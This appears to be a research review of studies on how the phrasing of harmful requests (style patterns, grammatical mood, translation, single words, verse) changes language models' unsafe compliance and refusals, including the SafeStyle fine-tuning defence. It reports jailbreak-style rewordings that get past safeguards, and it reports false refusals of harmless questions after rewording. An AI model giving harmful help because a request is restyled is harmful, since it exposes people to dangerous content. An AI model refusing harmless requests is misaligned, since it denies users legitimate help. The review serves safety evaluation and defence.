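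Inflation was positive for 32 of the 36 models, and chance is very unlikely to explain the overall difference (p = 0.0002). It was largest in the Mistral family, while Gemma and Llama models showed little inflation or even the reverse. Two other AI judges, both built to assess safety, produced much the same pattern. Neither larger nor newer models were less affected, although the newest dated from early 2025. Many of the 36 models are different sizes or versions of the same model, so their results are not independent.

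### Whether a bare phrase is still a request

Someone who types only "healthy snacks" might want a definition, a recipe or a shopping list, so a model could reply with general remarks or ask what the person means. A harmful phrase on its own is ambiguous in the same way. Models may therefore have helped more with harmful requests that used the pattern because it made clear what the user wanted, rather than because it weakened their safeguards.

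The words that GPT-4o removed weren't always about style. Sometimes it removed only "How can I", which turns a phrase into a question but hardly specifies a style. In other cases it also removed details of what the person wanted.

Xiao and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a smaller controlled test. They picked 50 subjects by hand and combined each with six patterns of their own, which asked for a list, a poem, a news story, a legal document, Shakespearean English or computer code. Averaged over the 36 models, every pattern raised unsafe compliance, by between 1.5 and 28.7 percentage points.

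The comparison still seems to have been with the bare phrase, so the objection applies here too. But turning the phrase into a complete request probably doesn't fully explain the increases, because all six patterns do that and the largest increase was 19 times the smallest. The smallest increase also suggests that completing the request adds little by itself, unless that pattern also made models more cautious.

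The effect is also less uniform in the controlled test than in the main experiment. The paper gives the number of affected models for five of the patterns, and it ranges from 16 to 31 out of 36. The patterns also call for different kinds of text. A poem about a subject and a legal document about it would contain different amounts of usable detail, even if the model complied equally with both requests.

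A more direct test would compare two complete requests on the same subject, such as "Create a list of healthy snacks" and "What are some healthy snacks?" Both are clear, so any difference in unsafe compliance would have to come from whether the request is phrased as a command or a question.

### Attention to the pattern

Xiao and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. When a language model processes a token, *attention weights* control how much it draws on each earlier token. For each request, the researchers averaged the weights on the pattern's tokens and subtracted the average for the subject's tokens. In a made-up example, the words in "create a list of" have an average weight of 0.12 and those in "healthy snacks" have 0.08, so the difference is 0.04.

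Models with a larger difference tended to have more inflation, but the rank correlation was 0.46, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' ranks. The correlation disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks. It may also partly reflect other differences between the companies' training methods, since Mistral models were generally highest on both measures and Gemma models were low on both. Researchers also disagree about how much attention weights reveal about why a model produces an output.

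The researchers also searched the OLMo models' public instruction-tuning data. Patterns that led to unsafe compliance shared more two-word sequences with these data than patterns that didn't. A model trained on thousands of harmless requests beginning "create a list of" may have learned to treat those words as a sign of a harmless request.

### Fine-tuning on harmless lists and poems

To test this idea, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers by GPT-4o. They prepared several versions of the instructions, including one that asked for each answer as a list, one that asked for a poem, and one with no style pattern. For example, an instruction to explain the role of analytics in marketing became "Write a poem to explain the role of analytics in marketing." They removed any answers that touched on safety, then tested the fine-tuned models on the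 2,134 harmful requests, reworded in the same forms.

Unsafe compliance rose after every kind of fine-tuning, as earlier research on fine-tuning with harmless data had found. It rose most when the harmful requests had the same form as the training data. Models trained on poems became especially likely to comply with harmful requests for poems, and models trained on lists with harmful requests for lists. Training on lists also increased compliance with harmful requests in other forms. Training on the original instructions, which mixed styles, increased unsafe compliance the least. When half of the training data had no style pattern, matching the form of the request to the training data had a much weaker effect.

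Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem of the bare phrase by comparing responses to the same complete requests before and after training, so the requests can't have become clearer.

In another test, the researchers checked whether the model had learned to react to particular words instead of a style. They reworded the harmful requests so that they still asked for a list but didn't use the words from the training data. Unsafe compliance still rose substantially, but it rose much less when the requests shared only an opening word with the training data. The model had apparently learned to associate the requested form, not just its usual wording, with harmless content.

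### The SafeStyle defence

A law firm that fine-tunes a model to draft legal documents could accidentally weaken the model's safeguards. Xiao and colleagues propose a defence, SafeStyle, that adds 50 safety examples to the training data, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Developers already use such examples, but SafeStyle rewords the harmful requests to match the style of the other training data. In the law firm's case, the harmful requests would all ask for legal documents.

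Many training datasets contain a mixture of styles. For these, GPT-4o extracts the style patterns, and the developer samples ten two-word sequences from them, favouring common ones. GPT-4o then incorporates one or more of the sequences into each safety example.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 instructions in each of six styles. For four of those styles, the table shows the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe compliance when harmful requests were in the same style as the training data.

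| Safety examples added | List | Poem | News story | Legal document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 |
| In varied styles | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 |
| In the matching style (SafeStyle) | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 |

Ordinary safety examples were enough for lists, but not for the other three styles. With SafeStyle, unsafe compliance ended below its starting level in all 18 combinations of model and style. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on two real collections of instructions. Including those results, SafeStyle gave the lowest unsafe compliance in 23 of 24 comparisons with five existing defences and no defence. The fine-tuned models' answers to ordinary requests stayed about as good, and SafeStyle ranked fourth of the seven options on average.

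Matching the style of the safety examples mattered less on the real collections. Fine-tuning Llama on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions, raised unsafe compliance by 41.6 points without safety examples. Unsafe compliance fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. A developer whose data already contain many styles can therefore expect only a small extra benefit from matching the style.

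Xiao and colleagues also report that SafeStyle protects against harmful requests in styles absent from the training data. Their evidence is weak, because most of the defences changed unsafe compliance by less than two points in that test. A model whose unsafe compliance falls below its starting level may also be refusing more often in general, including when asked harmless questions about dangerous subjects. The researchers didn't measure such false refusals, and could have missed them because they assessed usefulness with AlpacaEval, whose requests are mostly everyday ones.

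SafeStyle is meant for developers who want to keep a model safe. It does not stop someone from deliberately fine-tuning an open model on harmful data.

### Commands and other kinds of sentence

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, compared complete requests with one another, which removes the doubt about bare phrases. They took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and had a model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms. They then gave all eight versions to 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

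Every model was more likely to give harmful help with at least one of the other forms than with the command, and the same form was the worst for all 16. The increase ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points. These figures count a request as successful if any of ten attempts got harmful help, which makes weaknesses look larger than they would in a single attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

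1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

For a small Gemma 2 model, the increase was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 points with one attempt and no randomness in the output.

Harmful requests were about equally detectable from the models' internal activations in every form, with an accuracy of around 70%. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models can still recognise harm when the grammar changes but are less likely to act on it. In the small Gemma model, they found an internal feature that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse all the harmful requests it had previously answered in other forms, but the model also began to refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless requests on similar subjects.

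They then examined three developers' post-training data. Depending on the dataset and stage, between 59 and 87% of users' messages ended in a command rather than a question. To test whether this imbalance matters, they trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model twice, once with safety examples that were all commands and once with examples that varied in grammar. The varied examples cut unsafe compliance with the worst grammatical form from 85 to 8%, and the model did about as well on general tests. But unsafe compliance with commands rose from 0 to 23%, perhaps because the same number of examples had to cover eight forms.

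Xiao and colleagues associate patterns that are common in training data with more unsafe compliance, and "Create a list of" is a very common one. It is also a command, and Klerings and colleagues found that models refused commands the most reliably. The two findings are compatible if refusal depends on how often a form appears with refusals. Training data contains many harmless requests for lists and relatively few refusals of them, so models learn that requests for lists are usually acceptable. Most of the refusals in the data are responses to commands, so models learn to refuse harmful commands in particular. Both remedies work by adding refusals in the forms that had too few.

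### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, asked how much a benchmark misses by using only one wording of each request. They took 370 harmful requests from two benchmarks and prepared four more versions of each in advance: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Every model received the same texts. In some earlier experiments, the model under test had to translate or rephrase the request, so the results depended on its skill at rewriting as well as its safety.

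The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it contained usable harmful help. None of the models came from the judge's developer, which rules out one source of bias.

No single wording produced the highest rate of unsafe compliance in all five models. Averaged over the models, the rate was 12.4% with the original wording and between 7.9% and 12.5% with the others. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a new wording and the original, made separately for each model, showed a significant difference. Unsafe compliance fell in five of these and rose in one, by 5.9 percentage points.

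The tests could easily have missed moderate effects. In a typical comparison, only 26 of the 370 requests got different verdicts under the two wordings. Such a test would reliably detect a difference only if about 20 of those 26 changed in the same direction.

Some of the decreases may also have little to do with caution. With one of the new wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe compliance fell from 14.9% to 7.8%, but its refusals also fell, from 71.4% to 58.6%. At least a third of its answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, compared with about a seventh for the original wording. Zhou and colleagues limited every answer to 256 tokens, and they acknowledge that this could cut off an answer before it reached anything harmful. Some of these answers might have been unsafe with a longer limit.

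### How failures add up when the average stays level

An average can stay the same while the requests behind it change. Suppose a benchmark has three harmful requests, and a researcher tries each in three wordings:

| Request | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| B | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| C | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
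| Unsafe compliance | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The wording matters even though each wording gives the same score, because the model gives harmful help with different requests depending on the wording. The last column shows the *union* of the failures, which is the share of requests that get harmful help in at least one wording, and here that includes all three. If request A had been the only failure under every wording, the last column would also have shown 33%.

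The results of Zhou and colleagues fall between these extremes. The table gives unsafe compliance as a share of the 370 requests. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other wording.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | Any of the five | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6% |
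| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18% |

Each model handled some requests safely in the original wording but not in another. The number of these requests is the third column of figures minus the first, and it ranges from 5 to 13% of all 370. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 48, or 15% of the 315 requests that the model handled safely in the original wording.

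The failures overlapped a good deal. If they had fallen on requests at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed on about 42% of the requests in at least one wording:

1 − (0.851 × 0.857 × 0.922 × 0.935 × 0.927) = 0.42

Each factor here is the share of safe answers for one wording. The actual figure was 27.8%, so some requests were hard for the model in several wordings. The overlap was greater for GPT-4o mini, where the figure was 16.8% instead of the 37% expected at random.

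On average, testing with one wording revealed 53% of the failures found with all five, and testing with three revealed 85%. These percentages depend on the choice of wordings. Three of the four new versions came from the same translation software, so they may resemble one another more than wordings real users would choose. A sixth wording could also reveal failures not found with these five, which would lower the percentages.

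Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with one wording underestimate unsafe compliance, whereas Xiao and colleagues say that benchmark scores are inflated. Zhou and colleagues compare the scores with how often a request succeeds in at least one of several wordings, which matters if someone can keep trying. Xiao and colleagues compare them with the rate for the bare subject, which they treat as the true rate. This is harder to justify because people usually write complete requests. The original wordings gave quite a good estimate of how often a typical single request succeeds, since their average was near the top of the range for the five wordings.

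### Checking for noise

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If each answer had a small random chance of being unsafe, five attempts would produce more failures than one, whatever the wording. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent each of the 370 requests in its original wording five times to both GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. As in the main experiment, they set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero.

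Repeating the 370 requests unchanged altered no verdicts for GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3, even though almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. Rewording the requests changed 34 verdicts from safe to unsafe for GPT-4o mini and 23 for DeepSeek-V3, so random variation in the answers can't explain these new failures.

The check doesn't cover the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures. It also doesn't rule out mistakes by the judge. Repeated answers to the same prompt are similar, so the judge's verdict would probably stay the same even if it was wrong. Answers to different wordings vary more, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it mislabelled just 1% of safe answers, independently each time, four extra wordings would add nearly four percentage points of false failures. A person who labelled 185 of the answers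 without seeing the judge's verdicts mostly agreed with it in both languages, but 185 answers are too few to rule out a 1% error rate.

Changes in meaning don't seem to explain the result. The judge rated the paraphrases and both versions involving Chinese as keeping the original intent in 92 to 94% of cases, and the indirect questions in 82%. Excluding the requests judged to have changed intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

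Chatbots normally run with some randomness, so they may refuse a request one time and comply with the same request another time. Zhou and colleagues therefore expect more failures in ordinary use than they measured.

### Harmless requests that become refused

The last column of the table shows that rewording can also cause false refusals. Models refused a reworded version of 6 to 18% of the harmless requests they had answered in the original wording. These requests came from XSTest, a collection of questions that look dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had more new false refusals than new unsafe answers.

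This suggests that rewording can change the models' decisions in both directions, not only weaken their safeguards. The comparison is rough because the harmless requests weren't matched to the harmful ones by subject. XSTest also consists of borderline cases, where a small change could easily tip the decision, so everyday requests would probably produce far fewer new refusals.

Persona instructions can also cause or prevent refusals. In examples from *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026), assigning traits to a small Llama model led it to comply with a harmful request it had previously refused and to refuse a harmless one it had previously answered. Further training could stop such reversals.

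### Single words and whole poems

Adding or replacing a single word can change whether a model refuses a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Adding an alarming but irrelevant word to a request raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. When a model had wrongly refused a harmless request, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points. Some words that name a writing style also made refusals less likely.

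Changing one word in harmful requests lowered refusal rates by 8 to 23 points but raised the harmfulness of the answers by at most 4. Part of this gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with one, even if it then helped. Some of the new answers may also have been vague or cautious. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results likewise show that a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

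This sensitivity to words may help explain the results for bare phrases. The request "create a list of healthy snacks" adds four neutral words to the bare phrase "healthy snacks". If a model reacts to alarming words, it may react more strongly to a bare harmful phrase than to the same phrase in a longer, ordinary-looking request. This is a guess, because neither group of researchers tested it.

Changing the form of the whole request can have a larger effect. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that, across model families, models complied with harmful requests more often when they were written in verse than in prose.

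### Samples of a person's writing

All these experiments changed the wording of the harmful request or the data used to train the model. None of them put samples of a person's writing in the prompt, as someone would to get an email in their own voice. Experiments on imitation, such as *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used such samples but did not test refusals.

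The closest test is in *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which put five harmless examples of dialogue in the prompt before a harmful request. With neutral examples, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe compliance rate was 2.8%, compared with 3.3% without examples. The full test set had about 380 requests, so the difference is about two answers and could easily be due to chance. Adding examples to a prompt that already assigned a personality also lowered unsafe compliance on average in all four models tested. But the examples were short dialogues written to show a personality trait, not texts by a real author.

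The result may not hold for other models either. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmless examples with harmful ones and found that the harmless ones lowered unsafe compliance in two models, raised it slightly in a third and had no clear effect in a fourth.

Writing samples in a prompt could make a model either more or less likely to refuse a harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless poems made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests for poems, and samples in a prompt might have a weaker version of the same effect. But examples of ordinary, helpful writing might lead the model to act in its usual role, which includes refusing. Researchers could test this by giving models the same harmful requests with no samples, with several texts by one person, and with neutral text of the same length. The neutral text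 would show whether any change came from the person's style or just from a longer prompt. A matching set of harmless requests would show whether the samples also caused false refusals.
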